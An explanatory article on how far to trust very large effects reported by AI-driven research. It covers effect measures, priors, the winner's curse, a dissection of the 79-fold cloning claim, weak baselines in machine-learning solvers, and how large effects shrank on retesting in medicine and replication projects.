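# How far to trust unusually large effects reported by AI-driven research

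## Effect sizes, priors and AI-driven discovery

AI-driven discovery is research in which an AI system proposes the hypotheses or candidates, designs the experiments or analyses the data, and people do the rest. It has had real successes. In *Introductory Notes*, an overview of AI in science for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Manyika (2026) points to the prediction and design of protein structures, which won three scientists the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He also concedes that announcements in the field have included "hyperbole, overstatement, false claims", and as Google's president for research he has little reason to exaggerate the failures.

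Some of these announcements report effects many times larger than any previously reported in the field. Referees, funders and ordinary readers then have to decide how much of the result to believe. Believing a false result wastes money and may harm patients, while dismissing a true one means losing the benefits of the discovery. The concepts needed for this decision are older than AI and come mostly from medical statistics. Using them requires no mathematics harder than logarithms.

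### Measuring an effect and its error

An effect size measures how much an intervention changes an outcome. In a hypothetical trial of 40 patients, 12 of the 20 who receive a new drug recover, compared with 4 of the 20 who receive a placebo.

Statisticians call the probability of an outcome its risk, even when the outcome is good. The risk of recovery is 12/20 = 0.60 on the drug and 4/20 = 0.20 on the placebo, so the risk difference is 0.40 and the relative risk is 0.60/0.20 = 3.0. The odds of recovery are the number of patients who recover divided by the number who do not. They are 12/8 = 1.5 on the drug and 4/16 = 0.25 on the placebo, so the odds ratio is 1.5/0.25 = 6.0.

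So the same 40 patients yield a "threefold" and a "sixfold" effect, and both figures are correct. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* that the odds ratio is always further from 1 than the relative risk, and that the gap widens as the outcome becomes more common. The choice of measure can therefore decide whether an effect counts as very large. A usual cut-off in medicine is an odds ratio or relative risk of at least 5 (or at most 0.2, where the treatment makes the outcome rarer), and the invented drug meets it on the odds ratio but not on the relative risk.

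Another 40 patients would have given another number. The standard error is the typical size of this random error in an estimate. For ratios, statisticians work it out on the scale of natural logarithms, for a reason that Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, illustrate with a halving and a doubling. The two ought to cancel out, yet the average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25. Their logarithms, −0.69 and 0.69, do average to zero. The logarithm of the trial's odds ratio is 1.792, and its standard error is the square root of the summed reciprocals of the four counts:

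√(1/12 + 1/8 + 1/4 + 1/16) = 0.722

Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives the z-value, here 1.792/0.722 = 2.48. If the drug did nothing, a z-value at least this far from zero, in either direction, would occur by chance in about one in 77 such trials. That probability, 0.013, is the p-value. By convention, a result is statistically significant when the z-value is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. The drug's result is significant, though the 95% confidence interval, the range of odds ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 1.5 to 25.

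The size of an effect and the strength of the evidence for it are therefore separate matters. If the invented trial were half the size, with 6 recoveries among 10 patients against 2 among 10, the odds ratio would still be 6.0, but the standard error would rise to 1.02 and the z-value would drop to 1.76, which is not significant. A real trial, which Monaghan and colleagues use as their teaching example, found a much smaller effect with much stronger evidence. Men took the drug dutasteride or a placebo for four years, and prostate cancer appeared in 659 of 3,305 on dutasteride and 858 of 3,424 on the placebo. The relative risk is 0.80 and the odds ratio 0.74. Because the trial included so many men, the standard error of the log odds ratio is only 0.059, and the z-value is −5.0. If the drug had no effect, chance would produce a gap that wide in fewer than one in a million trials.

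### Prior, likelihood ratio and posterior

A z-value describes how surprising the data would be if the treatment did nothing. A reviewer wants to know something different, namely how probable it is that the treatment works, and no trial can supply that by itself. It depends also on how plausible the claim was beforehand. The prior is the probability a person gives the claim before taking the result into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Bayes' theorem connects them, most conveniently in odds:

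posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) notes that separating this ratio from the prior helps people identify the source of a disagreement, because those who disagree about the prior can often still agree on how well each hypothesis predicts the data.

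If one in ten drugs of this kind works, the prior odds are 1 to 9. *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) gives the likelihood ratio of a significant result from a single unbiased study as (1 − β)/α. Here α is the chance that a useless drug passes the significance test, usually 0.05, and 1 − β, the study's power, is the chance that a working drug passes. With a power of 0.80, the ratio is 0.80/0.05 = 16. The posterior odds are then 16 to 9, so a significant result raises the probability that the drug works from 10% to 64%, which is less than many readers would suppose.

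The 40-patient trial does not justify even that much confidence. Pauker's ratio treats all significant results alike, and a p-value of 0.013 is nearer the weak end of that range than the strong end. *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a guide to testing for the absence of an effect, gives an upper limit, derived by the statisticians Benjamin and Berger, on the Bayes factor, which is a likelihood ratio averaged over the sizes that the effect might have. The limit is 1 divided by (−e × p × ln p), where e is about 2.718. For p = 0.013 it is 6.5. The posterior odds are then at most 6.5 to 9, a probability of 42%, so on this prior the drug with the sixfold odds ratio is still more likely useless than not. For the dutasteride trial the limit is in the tens of thousands, so even a reviewer who started from a very sceptical prior could be persuaded.

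Pauker's word "unbiased" also matters, because a miscalibrated instrument or a bug in the analysis can produce a significant result whether or not the drug works. If the result is equally likely in both cases, its likelihood ratio is 1, and it should not change anyone's belief about whether the drug works.

### The winner's curse

The analysis so far assumes that a laboratory ran one trial and reported it. If it instead tested 100 ineffective drugs, each in its own trial with the standard error of 0.722 found above, most of the log odds ratios would be near zero. The largest would be, on average, about 2.5 standard errors above zero, at 1.81, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 6.1. A laboratory that published only that trial would therefore report something very like the sixfold result for a drug that doesn't work.

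Suppose instead that each of the hundred drugs truly doubles the odds of recovery. The random errors are the same as before, but they now vary around a larger true effect, so the largest odds ratio will typically be about 12. The published claim is right that the drug helps, but it overstates the odds ratio by a factor of six. This is an example of the winner's curse, in which results selected for being large or significant tend to overstate the true effect, even when nobody cheats.

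The severity of the winner's curse depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the true effect divided by the standard error of its estimate. In *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved that, for normally distributed estimates and a fixed significance threshold, the exaggeration ratio (the reported effect divided by the true one) depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio and grows as the signal weakens. Their formula gives an average exaggeration of about 2.5 among significant results when the true effect equals one standard error, but only about 1.13 when power is 80%. They also proved that a stricter threshold makes the exaggeration worse, so the usual remedy for false positives also increases the overestimation of true effects that reach significance.

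In a small, noisy study, noise can lift a small effect over the significance threshold, and the same noise inflates the estimate, as *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* explains. Many researchers intuitively assume instead that an effect must be strong if it reached significance in such a study against the odds. The statisticians Loken and Gelman named this the "what does not kill statistical significance makes it stronger" fallacy.

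Genetics shows the winner's curse clearly because researchers measure hundreds of thousands of variants in the same way and keep the few that pass a very strict threshold. For *An empirical investigation into the impact of winner's curse*, researchers randomly divided data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, into three equal parts, and did this 100 times. Some variants' associations with body mass index were up to five times larger in the divisions where they passed the threshold than on average across all 100. The inflation stayed under 25% for variants whose lowest p-value was 10⁻¹³ or less, which is extremely strong evidence.

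A search for psoriasis genes shows the same thing in an actual retest. *The projack*, a paper on correcting this bias, compares the odds ratios of the top ten variants, from about 480,000 tested, with those from a later, larger sample. All ten moved toward 1, but the largest, 2.78, moved comparatively little. This is a reason not to discount results simply for being large. In a sample of 2,750 people, an odds ratio that far from 1 can be many standard errors away from it, in which case selection inflates it very little. Both studies concern only chance, so they don't show how often a large effect comes from a faulty measurement.

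The winner's curse can also lead people to reject true findings. Tanboga (2026) describes how this happens in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*. A small trial reports a hazard ratio (a ratio of the rates at which events occur) of 0.65, and its investigators calculate that they need 500 patients to confirm it. The true ratio is 0.92, which 500 patients are far too few to detect. The second trial therefore comes out negative, and people conclude that the first result was false, although the drug does help a little. The remedy for the inflated estimate is shrinkage, a calculation that uses a prior to pull a reported estimate toward values typical for effects of that kind.

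### Three ways AI produces results

In screening, an AI system scores far more candidates than any laboratory could test, and people test those with the best scores. Melis Anahtar of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and her colleagues trained a neural network on 38,650 molecules whose effect on the gonorrhoea bacterium they knew, then used it to screen 6.1 million, as Nature reported. Breindl (2026) reports in *Going after gonorrhea with artificial intelligence* that the work, published in June 2026, led to molecules that were effective in mice and in a laboratory model of human tissue. The Antibiotics-AI Project's *Harnessing AI to discover & design novel antibiotics* gives a total of more than 70 billion molecules screened by computer, which yielded nine new antibiotics. As in the hundred-drug example, but on a far larger scale, the top scores in such a search are likely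 to overstate how good the candidates are. A fresh laboratory measurement of a chosen molecule avoids that particular inflation, unless the laboratory tests many molecules and again reports only the best.

In a closed loop, the AI system proposes an experiment, receives the result and proposes the next one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes such a loop, in which the company connected GPT-5 to the automated laboratory of the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks and cut the cost of making proteins without living cells by 40%. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that such laboratories now work around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. Selection can occur in every round of a loop, because a lucky reading can decide what the system tries next. Repeating the best condition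 would reveal the luck, but only if someone requests the repeat. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, acknowledge that laboratories have confirmed some findings produced by AI systems, but describe the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal".

AI systems also find patterns in existing data. The best-known case is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which learned from existing biological data. According to Manyika, more than 3.3 million scientists have used its predicted structures, which cover over 200 million proteins. Such work can be fast and cheap because it requires no new experiments, but without them any fault in the old data carries over into the new result. An AI system can also try thousands of analyses on one dataset in an afternoon, and a paper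 may describe only one of them.

However a result was produced, the reviewer has to judge whether the effect is real and, if so, how large it is. A real effect can still be much smaller than reported. In the case where all hundred drugs doubled the odds, the effect in the published trial was real, but the true odds ratio was 2 and the paper reported 12.

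## Restating the claim in comparable terms

Before deciding how much of an effect to believe, a reviewer has to establish what the effect is. "Fifty times better" leaves out the outcome, the comparator (whatever the new method was tested against), the unit and the number of independent repeats. It also doesn't specify whether the figure is a single effect or several multiplied together. A reviewer needs all these details to compare the claim sensibly with earlier results in the field.

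The meaning of a number can depend on which outcome was measured. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* reports that proteins redesigned with a small specialised language model gave more than 50-fold higher expression of "stem cell reprogramming markers", molecules that indicate a cell is turning back into a stem cell, than the natural proteins did. The reviewer should record this as a claim about markers, because a 50-fold increase in a marker does not mean 50 times as many stem cells, let alone a 50-fold benefit to a patient.

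### What the 79-fold figure measures

In December 2025 OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio announced that the language model GPT-5 had made DNA cloning 79 times more efficient. Cloning here means getting bacteria to copy a chosen piece of DNA. It has two steps, as *An Optimized Transformation Protocol for Escherichia coli BW3KD* explains, and improving either one helps. In assembly, researchers join the piece to other DNA, usually a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria will copy. In transformation, bacteria take up the joined DNA. The bacteria that succeed grow into visible colonies, which researchers count.

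OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) measures the number of sequencing-confirmed clones obtained from a fixed amount of input DNA. It compares the result with that of HiFi, a commercial assembly kit from New England Biolabs, used with ordinary handling of the bacteria. The test was an easy job, joining the gene for a fluorescent protein to a very common plasmid. OpenAI concedes that the improvements are specific to this set-up and doesn't expect the new assembly reaction to compete with the standard kit for most purposes. A researcher who needs one correct clone can usually get it already, so the extra colonies matter mainly to people building large collections of DNA variants.

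In each of five rounds, GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 assembly reactions, people carried them out, and the best results went into the next prompt, for a total of 44 reactions. Transformation had a single round of 13 protocols. The team measured each of these 57 conditions once. It then retested the top eight assembly reactions over a wider range of DNA dilutions, and many showed smaller effects than before. OpenAI's explanation is that many of the high scorers belonged to one family of reactions with very erratic yields, so a single "jackpot" plate could carry the whole family into later rounds. The strongest surviving candidate, a reaction from the fifth round, did reproduce its original performance.

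The 79-fold figure comes from three independent validation experiments run after the screen, so it is more reliable than the highest of 57 single measurements would have been. Three is still a small number, and OpenAI's error bars show standard deviations, which describe the spread between repeats. A 95% confidence interval for the mean of three repeats extends about 2.5 standard deviations either way, so a reader who mistakes the bar for the margin of error will think the result is much more precise than it is. The project that developed the protocol also ran the repeats, and no outside laboratory appears to have published a repetition in the year since.

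### Splitting the figure into its parts

OpenAI tested the two halves of the new procedure separately as well as together.

| Change to the standard protocol | Clones relative to the standard protocol |
|---|---|
| New enzymes in the assembly step | 2.6-fold |
| Concentrated cells in the transformation step | 36-fold |
| Both, if the two gains multiplied exactly | 94-fold |
| Both, as measured | 79-fold |

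The combined improvement, 79-fold, is nearly the product of the two gains, 94-fold, as one would expect of two successive steps. The company calls it "additive", but adding the gains would give only about 38-fold. The shortfall from 94 to 79 could be chance, given three repeats, or the two changes may overlap a little in what they achieve. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied effects add up, the cells account for nearly four-fifths of the combined effect.

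This matters because the interesting part of the claim accounts for the smaller gain. OpenAI says GPT-5 "introduced a novel mechanism that improved cloning efficiency by 79x". The mechanism uses two proteins, gp32, which keeps loose DNA ends from tangling, and RecA, which helps each end find its match. These proteins account for the 2.6x gain. The 36x gain comes from spinning the bacteria down in a centrifuge, removing half the liquid and resuspending them in the rest.

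A 2.6-fold gain from two added proteins doesn't need extraordinary evidence, because an earlier additive that OpenAI cites, a heat-stable DNA-binding protein, improved this type of assembly about 2.5-fold. OpenAI also tested whether the gain disappeared when the new proteins were left out. Either protein alone gave fewer clones than the unmodified kit, and both together gave the 2.6-fold gain. OpenAI's accounts of these tests don't quite agree, since the main text lists a version without RecA and a version without either protein, while a caption describes each protein on its own. The version without either protein is the most important to check, because the new protocol also changes temperatures and timings, and only that version shows the effect of those changes alone. According to the main text, it did worse than the full protocol, which supports the claim that the proteins matter.

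Concentrating the cells has also been tried before, with a much smaller gain. In *A comparison and optimization of methods and factors affecting the transformation*, Chan, Verma and colleagues (2013) packed bacteria four times more densely before freezing them and obtained at least a four-fold gain in all six strains they tried. GPT-5 proposed removing half the liquid, which only doubles the density, so a 36-fold gain is far out of proportion to theirs. OpenAI acknowledges that others had concentrated cells at an earlier stage, and attributes its own larger gain to more contact between DNA and cells and to the loss of some inhibitory buffer, which would sharpen the heat shock that drives the DNA in. That may be right, but the announcement describes no removal test for this half of the procedure, such as changing the buffer while leaving the density alone, even though this half produces most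 of the reported improvement.

The unit also makes the ratio harder to interpret. NEB's *Chemical Transformation Tips* defines transformation efficiency as the number of colonies that a microgram of DNA would produce in a given volume of cells. As Chan and colleagues point out, the usual formula doesn't account for that volume or for how many cells it contains. A tube with four times as many bacteria can therefore look four times as efficient even if each cell is no better at taking up DNA. Handling also affects the figure. NEB says to expect a twofold loss in efficiency for every 10 minutes cut from the 30 minutes on ice, so slightly rushing the baseline experiment would inflate the ratio.

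The restated claim is roughly that, in a simple two-piece cloning test, a procedure proposed by GPT-5 yielded about 79 times as many verified clones from the same DNA as a standard kit with standard cell handling. The result comes from three experiments within the project that developed the procedure. Concentrating the cells raised the yield 36-fold by itself, and the new enzymes raised it 2.6-fold. This claim is less exciting than the headline, but parts of it are easier to believe. Miles Wang of OpenAI was similarly modest in Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work*, calling the result "a novel improvement" but "not a foundational breakthrough".

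Other headline figures are harder to separate into their components. The 40% saving that GPT-5 and Ginkgo Bioworks achieved in cell-free protein synthesis was a fall from $698 to $422 per gram. *Using a GPT-5 driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost* also reports a 27% rise in protein per litre. Cost per gram is cost per litre divided by grams per litre. If both figures refer to the same benchmark, the cost per litre fell to 0.605 × 1.27 = 0.77 of its earlier value, so cheaper ingredients and higher yield contributed about equally to the saving.

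The arithmetic doesn't show how much each change contributed, however. Buntz (2026) reports in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that the largest jump came at the third of six steps. At that step, the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and a preprint from the laboratory that held the record, and also switched to a better DNA template and a better cell extract. Measuring the model's share of the jump would require experiments that introduce these changes one at a time. GPT-5 does deserve some credit, because it had independently proposed the cheaper ingredient at the centre of the record-holders' recipe before it had access to the preprint.

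### Weak baselines

A claim with a clear outcome and a sensible unit can still mislead if the comparator was poor. The best-documented case comes from computational physics. Nick McGreivy, then a doctoral student at Princeton, wanted to use AI to speed up simulations of plasma. These simulations solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure and velocity change over space and time. Dozens of papers had reported that AI solved such equations faster than standard methods, sometimes a million times faster. In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, McGreivy recounts that the advantage usually disappeared when he compared the methods on equal terms.

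He and his supervisor then published a systematic review, *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024). They found 82 papers, published up to April 2023, that compared the speed of an AI solver for fluid-related equations with that of a standard method. The AI solver did better in 76 of them. The review counted a comparison as fair if the two methods were equally accurate or took equally long, and if the standard method was an efficient one for the problem. Of the 76 papers, 60 (79%) failed at least one of these conditions, 2 were doubtful and 14 met both.

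The rule about accuracy is easy to break without noticing. A standard solver divides space into a grid, and a coarser grid gives a faster but rougher answer. In two dimensions, halving the resolution in each direction leaves a quarter of the cells, and for many methods it also allows time steps twice as long, so the run takes about an eighth of the time. Halving the resolution three times makes such a solver about 500 times faster. If researchers train an AI model on the output of a very fine grid, accept a rougher answer from the model, and then time it against the fine grid, they will credit the AI with a speed-up that anyone could get by coarsening the grid.

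Papers broke the efficiency rule in several ways. One used a two-dimensional code as the baseline for a one-dimensional problem. Three reported the comparison with a weaker baseline in the abstract and the comparison with a stronger one only in the body or an appendix.

McGreivy and Hakim also re-ran ten of the comparisons with better baselines. In seven, the standard method beat the AI. One AI solver for a basic equation of physics had been reported as 12 times faster than the standard methods, but it was 35 to 500 times slower than a better one. In the other three comparisons, the AI kept a smaller advantage. The most cited paper of all had claimed a speed-up of up to 1,000-fold, which fell to about 7-fold. That is still useful, and a reviewer who rejected the paper for its weak baseline would have lost it. The seven failures in ten shouldn't be read as a rate for the field, because the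 two physicists mostly picked highly cited papers on simple problems.

Among the 14 papers that passed, the biggest speed-up given as a main result was four- to fivefold, while papers with weak baselines reported speed-ups of up to a millionfold. In this literature, then, a very large claim was some evidence that the comparison was unfair.

These percentages can't be assumed to hold in other fields. The review excluded weather and climate models, and Stephan Hoyer, who led a Google team that independently reached similar conclusions, moved to those problems because AI looked more promising there. Johannes Brandstetter, co-founder of a company that sells AI-driven simulations, replied that AI might do better on complex industrial problems. He has a commercial interest in that claim, but the re-run comparisons can't refute it because they mostly covered simple problems.

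A reviewer who finds no comparison with the usual method should suspect that it would have been unfavourable, and ask for it. McGreivy and Hakim randomly sampled 60 papers on another AI technique, the physics-informed neural network, which researchers knew to be slower than standard solvers for this kind of problem. Only 7 of the 60 reported its efficiency against a standard solver anywhere in the text. By contrast, 61 of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform a standard solver put the comparison in the abstract.

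The cloning claim passes this test only in part. HiFi is a widely used commercial product, so it is not an obsolete baseline. But its makers designed it for convenience, with everything in one tube at one temperature, and OpenAI deliberately dropped both constraints, so some of the new protocol's efficiency comes from giving up simplicity. For the transformation half, electroporation is a stronger baseline. It uses an electric pulse instead of a heat shock and generally yields more colonies. A laboratory that needs 79 times as many clones would want to see the new procedure outperform electroporation.

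### Ratios with a tiny denominator

A fold change is a ratio, so it can be enormous because its denominator is close to zero. *Seamless Insert-Plasmid Assembly at High Efficiency and Low Cost* reports an example in which the three enzymes of Gibson assembly, the reaction on which HiFi is based, were added one after another. The first enzyme gave more than 1,000 times as many colonies as putting the unjoined pieces of DNA into bacteria with no enzyme. The second increased the number of colonies another 3.7-fold, and the third did not increase it further.

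The complete mixture is therefore at least 3,700 times better than no enzymes, 3.7 times better than the first enzyme alone, and no better than the first two together. All three comparisons describe the same mixture on the same task, so an author who wanted an impressive number could choose the first without saying anything false.

Small baselines also make ratios imprecise. Suppose a baseline plate has 2 colonies and the new method's plate has 80, a 40-fold improvement. For counts like these, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is roughly √(1/80 + 1/2) = 0.72, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 10-fold to 160-fold. With 200 colonies against 8,000, the ratio is again 40, but the interval is only 35 to 46. Nearly all of the uncertainty in the first case comes from the two baseline colonies. If the baseline plate had by chance had one colony, the reported improvement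 would have been 80-fold. If twenty candidates share that baseline plate, a chance count of one instead of two doubles all twenty results, so their agreement with one another does not make the effect more credible.

The ratio also doesn't show how well the experiment worked. OpenAI had a robot repeat a comparison between the standard kit and one of GPT-5's early reactions. The robot found a 2.13-fold improvement and human researchers found a 2.39-fold improvement, but the robot's plates had only about a tenth as many colonies as the humans' plates. A reviewer of the 79-fold claim should therefore ask for the two colony counts used to calculate it.

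### Questions to answer before any statistics

The later calculations need an estimate and a standard error for one defined comparison. If a paper is unclear about any of the following, asking its authors is better than guessing.

- What exactly did the researchers measure, and is it the thing people care about or a marker for it?
- What are the raw numbers in both groups, before anyone divides one by the other?
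- Is the comparator the best method that a competent specialist would use for this job, and did it have to meet the same standard of accuracy, cost or convenience?
- Per what is the effect expressed (per microgram of DNA, per cell, per dollar, per hour), and does the ranking survive a change of unit?
- How many times did someone repeat the whole experiment from the beginning, as opposed to measuring one sample several times? Do the repeats include the baseline?
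- Does the headline figure come from the screen that selected the winner or from fresh measurements afterwards?
- Which changes make up the effect, how large is each alone, and what happens when the researchers remove them one at a time?
- Has anybody outside the original project obtained the result?

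## How much large effects have shrunk on retesting

Once a claim is in comparable terms, a reviewer can look up how similar claims fared when the effect was measured again. The later estimate was usually smaller. The best records of this decline come from medicine, largely thanks to Cochrane, an international organisation that gathers the trials of a treatment and combines their results in a meta-analysis. A meta-analysis is a weighted average in which more precise trials count for more.

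### Very large effects in medical trials

*Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions* (Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis, 2012) searched the Cochrane database for trials with very large effects, defined as a statistically significant odds ratio of at least 5. The search covered 85,002 comparisons, each between interventions on one yes-or-no outcome. The first published trial reported a very large effect in 9.7% of the comparisons, and only a later trial did in another 6.1%, for a total of nearly one in six.

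In meta-analyses that included the other trials of the same comparison, 90% of the very large effects from first trials became smaller, and the median odds ratio fell from 11.88 to 4.20. Of the very large effects from later trials, 98% became smaller, and the median fell from 10.02 to 2.60. The effects from later trials probably shrank more because the first trial of the same comparison had not found a significant very large effect, so they were already out of line with an earlier result.

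The meta-analyses include the trials that reported the large effects, so comparing against only the other trials would show a larger drop. But an odds ratio of 4.20 is still a big effect by medical standards, and the fact that 90% of the effects became smaller does not mean that 90% were false.

Nearly all of these effects came from small trials. The median first trial with a very large effect had 18 events (patients who had the outcome). If 18 events split 15 to 3 between the two groups, those two counts alone give the log odds ratio a standard error of √(1/15 + 1/3) = 0.63, so an odds ratio below about 3.5 cannot be statistically significant. Any significant effect found in a trial of this size will therefore be large.

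Pereira and colleagues examined a random sample of 500 comparisons in which a trial had reported a very large effect. In 46 of them (9.2%), the meta-analysis still gave a very large effect, with a p-value below 0.001. StatsChat's *Use this new treatment while it still works* (2012) quotes two of their examples, alarms that control bed-wetting in children and 5-aminosalicylic acid for relieving the symptoms of ulcerative colitis. None of the 46 concerned deaths. A technique for oxygenating the blood of newborns with severe respiratory failure was the only intervention in the whole database with a large and well-supported survival benefit. These trials therefore offer some precedent for very large effects on symptoms but almost none for a claim that a new treatment cuts deaths fivefold.

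### Why a p-value below 0.001 matters

Surgeons at Oxford used the same database to ask whether a trial with a large enough effect could make further trials unnecessary. McCulloch explains in *The role of randomised trials in surgery* that doctors who believe in a breakthrough often think it unethical to give half the patients something else. He and his colleagues hoped that a fivefold effect would nearly always be confirmed by later trials, and so could serve as the threshold for requiring no more evidence.

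Researchers looked for trials that found a statistically significant effect, with a relative risk of at least 5 or at most 0.2, on the main outcome of a Cochrane review. Each also needed a later trial in which at least 200 patients had the event and at least 200 did not. Only 44 of the 85,002 comparisons qualified. The early trials were small, with a median of 99 patients and 14 events. In 43 of the 44 cases the large trial found an effect closer to zero, and in 19 it found no significant effect in the same direction. Because the large trial did not include the early trial's patients, this is a cleaner test than a meta-analysis that combines both trials.

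The results differ when the 44 trials are split by the strength of their evidence. Among the 21 with a p-value below 0.001, the corresponding large trial confirmed an effect in 19. Subtracting these figures from the totals gives the results for the other 23.

| p-value in the early trial | Large trial found a significant effect in the same direction | Large trial did not | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
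| Below 0.001 | 19 | 2 | 90% |
| From 0.001 to 0.05 | 6 | 17 | 26% |
| All 44 trials | 25 | 19 | 57% |

All 44 trials had reported a very large effect, so a rule based on effect size alone would treat them alike. The p-value separated them well. It was below 0.001 in 19 of the 25 cases that the large trial confirmed (76%) and in 2 of the 19 that it did not (11%), a likelihood ratio of about 7. Someone who dismissed every very large effect from a small trial would have been wrong about 19 of the 21 with p-values below 0.001.

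The result of 19 out of 21 is quite uncertain. With only 21 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the share confirmed runs from about 71% to 97%. McCulloch says that the team looked for a rule that worked by raising the required effect size or the required significance. A cut-off chosen this way tends to look better than it is, just as the best of a hundred drugs does. The team found that the rule became fully reliable only for a 20-fold effect, but just four trials met that standard. A rule that was right 70% of the time would get all four right about a quarter of the time.

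"Confirmed" here means only that the effect exists. On retesting, 43 of the 44 effects moved toward zero, including at least 20 of the 21 with strong evidence. The low p-value was good evidence that an effect existed but poor evidence that it was as large as reported.

### Trials that stopped early

Investigators sometimes stop a trial early because the interim results look so good that continuing seems wrong. The estimated effect fluctuates as patients accumulate, so investigators who stop when it looks best are likely to stop on an upward swing. Montori and colleagues (2005), in *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit*, concluded that such trials show "implausibly large treatment effects", particularly when there are few events.

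Their review covered 143 trials, 92 of them in high-impact journals. According to *The orthopaedic trauma literature*, which summarises the review, the trials had recruited on average 63% of planned patients and ended after a median of 66 events. The median reduction in relative risk was 47%. The same paper found an even larger average reduction, 61%, in its own sample of orthopaedic trials, which averaged only 81 patients, and it raises the same doubt about them.

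Investigators stop trials early more often when a treatment really is very good, so a large reduction in risk in such a trial is not in itself proof of exaggeration. To account for this, Bassler and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit*, compared trials that stopped early with complete trials that addressed the same 63 questions. The relative risks in the early-stopped trials averaged 0.71 times those in the complete trials (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If a drug's relative risk is 0.80 in complete trials, a trial that stopped early would typically report about 0.57, so a 20% reduction in risk would look like 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the complete trials taken together showed no significant benefit.

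That comparison probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. Some trials that happened to overestimate the effect stopped early, so the trials left in the comparison group underestimate it slightly on average. But the gap is wide, and it appeared whether or not the investigators had followed a formal stopping rule. Large gaps occurred in trials with fewer than 500 events. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the researchers behind any result, medical or not, had decided in advance when to stop.

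### Replication projects

Cochrane's records depend on which treatments doctors happened to test again, whereas replication projects deliberately repeat published findings. The best known, by the Open Science Collaboration in 2015, tried to repeat 100 psychology studies. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) recounts that 97% of the original studies had reported significant effects but only 36% of the replications did, and that the replications' effects were on average about half as large as the originals'.

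The decline was steeper in preclinical cancer biology, the laboratory and animal work that precedes trials in patients. Errington and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, repeated 50 experiments from 23 papers. They measured effects as standardised mean differences, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Among effects originally reported as positive, the median fell from 2.96 to 0.43, and 97% became smaller. If measurements follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen treated sample exceeds a randomly chosen control 98% of the time at a difference of 2.96 and 62% of the time at 0.43, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

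The small size of the experiments explains much of this shrinkage. The median original effect was based on 8 samples. With four in each group, an ordinary t-test is significant only if the standardised difference exceeds about 1.7, so the typical replicated effect would not have been significant in an experiment of that size. The replications were not much bigger, with a median of 12 samples, so the share that reached significance (42 of 97, or 43%) is a poor guide to how many effects were real. In 79% of cases, the replication found an effect in the same direction as the original.

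*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, April 2026) reports the largest replication project so far, which tested 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals, in fields from economics to education. The researchers measured effects mainly as correlations, which run from −1 to 1. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original papers and 0.10 in the replications. The square of the correlation, which is the share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, fell from about 6% to 1%. Of the papers tested, 49% replicated, meaning that the new test gave a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original.

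The success rates of 36% and 49% depend on how large an effect the replications were designed to detect, so they are not the proportions of true findings. The psychology project based its sample sizes on the originally reported effects, as *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) points out, and calculated an average power of 92% to detect them. If the original estimate was twice the true effect, a replication planned for 92% power has only 39%. A success rate of 36% is therefore close to what we would expect if every effect were real but half as large as reported. The 2026 project used larger samples, with a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effects, but even that drops to about 45% when the true effect is two-fifths of the reported one.

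This arithmetic shows only that we cannot work out from the success rates how many of the effects were not real. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reanalysed the 2026 data with methods that combine each original result with its replication and correct for bias in the original. Depending on the method, 59% to 81% of the pairs showed some effect. The combined estimates were much closer to the replication than to the original, so a reader who averages the two will usually overestimate the effect.

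### The p-value in other fields

The medical finding about low p-values is similar to one from the replication projects. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) estimated, for a given original p-value, the chance that a repeat study of the same size would be significant in the same direction. They calculated this chance from the spread of true effects in each literature, which they inferred from the original studies after correcting for publication bias.

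| Literature | Original p = 0.05 | Original p = 0.01 | Original p = 0.005 | p-value needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental economics | 25% | 40% | 46% | 0.00006 |
| Psychology | 22% | 37% | 44% | 0.00005 |
| Social science experiments in *Nature* and *Science* | 10% | 23% | 33% | 0.0001 |

These figures look much worse than 19 out of 21, but they measure something different. The early medical trials had a median of 14 events and the later ones at least 200, so the later trials could detect effects much smaller than the first estimate. Vu and Faridani's hypothetical replication is no larger than the original study and can easily miss a real effect. When they adjusted for the sample sizes replicators actually used, their forecasts for 70 studies were about as accurate as prediction markets in which academics had bet on the outcomes.

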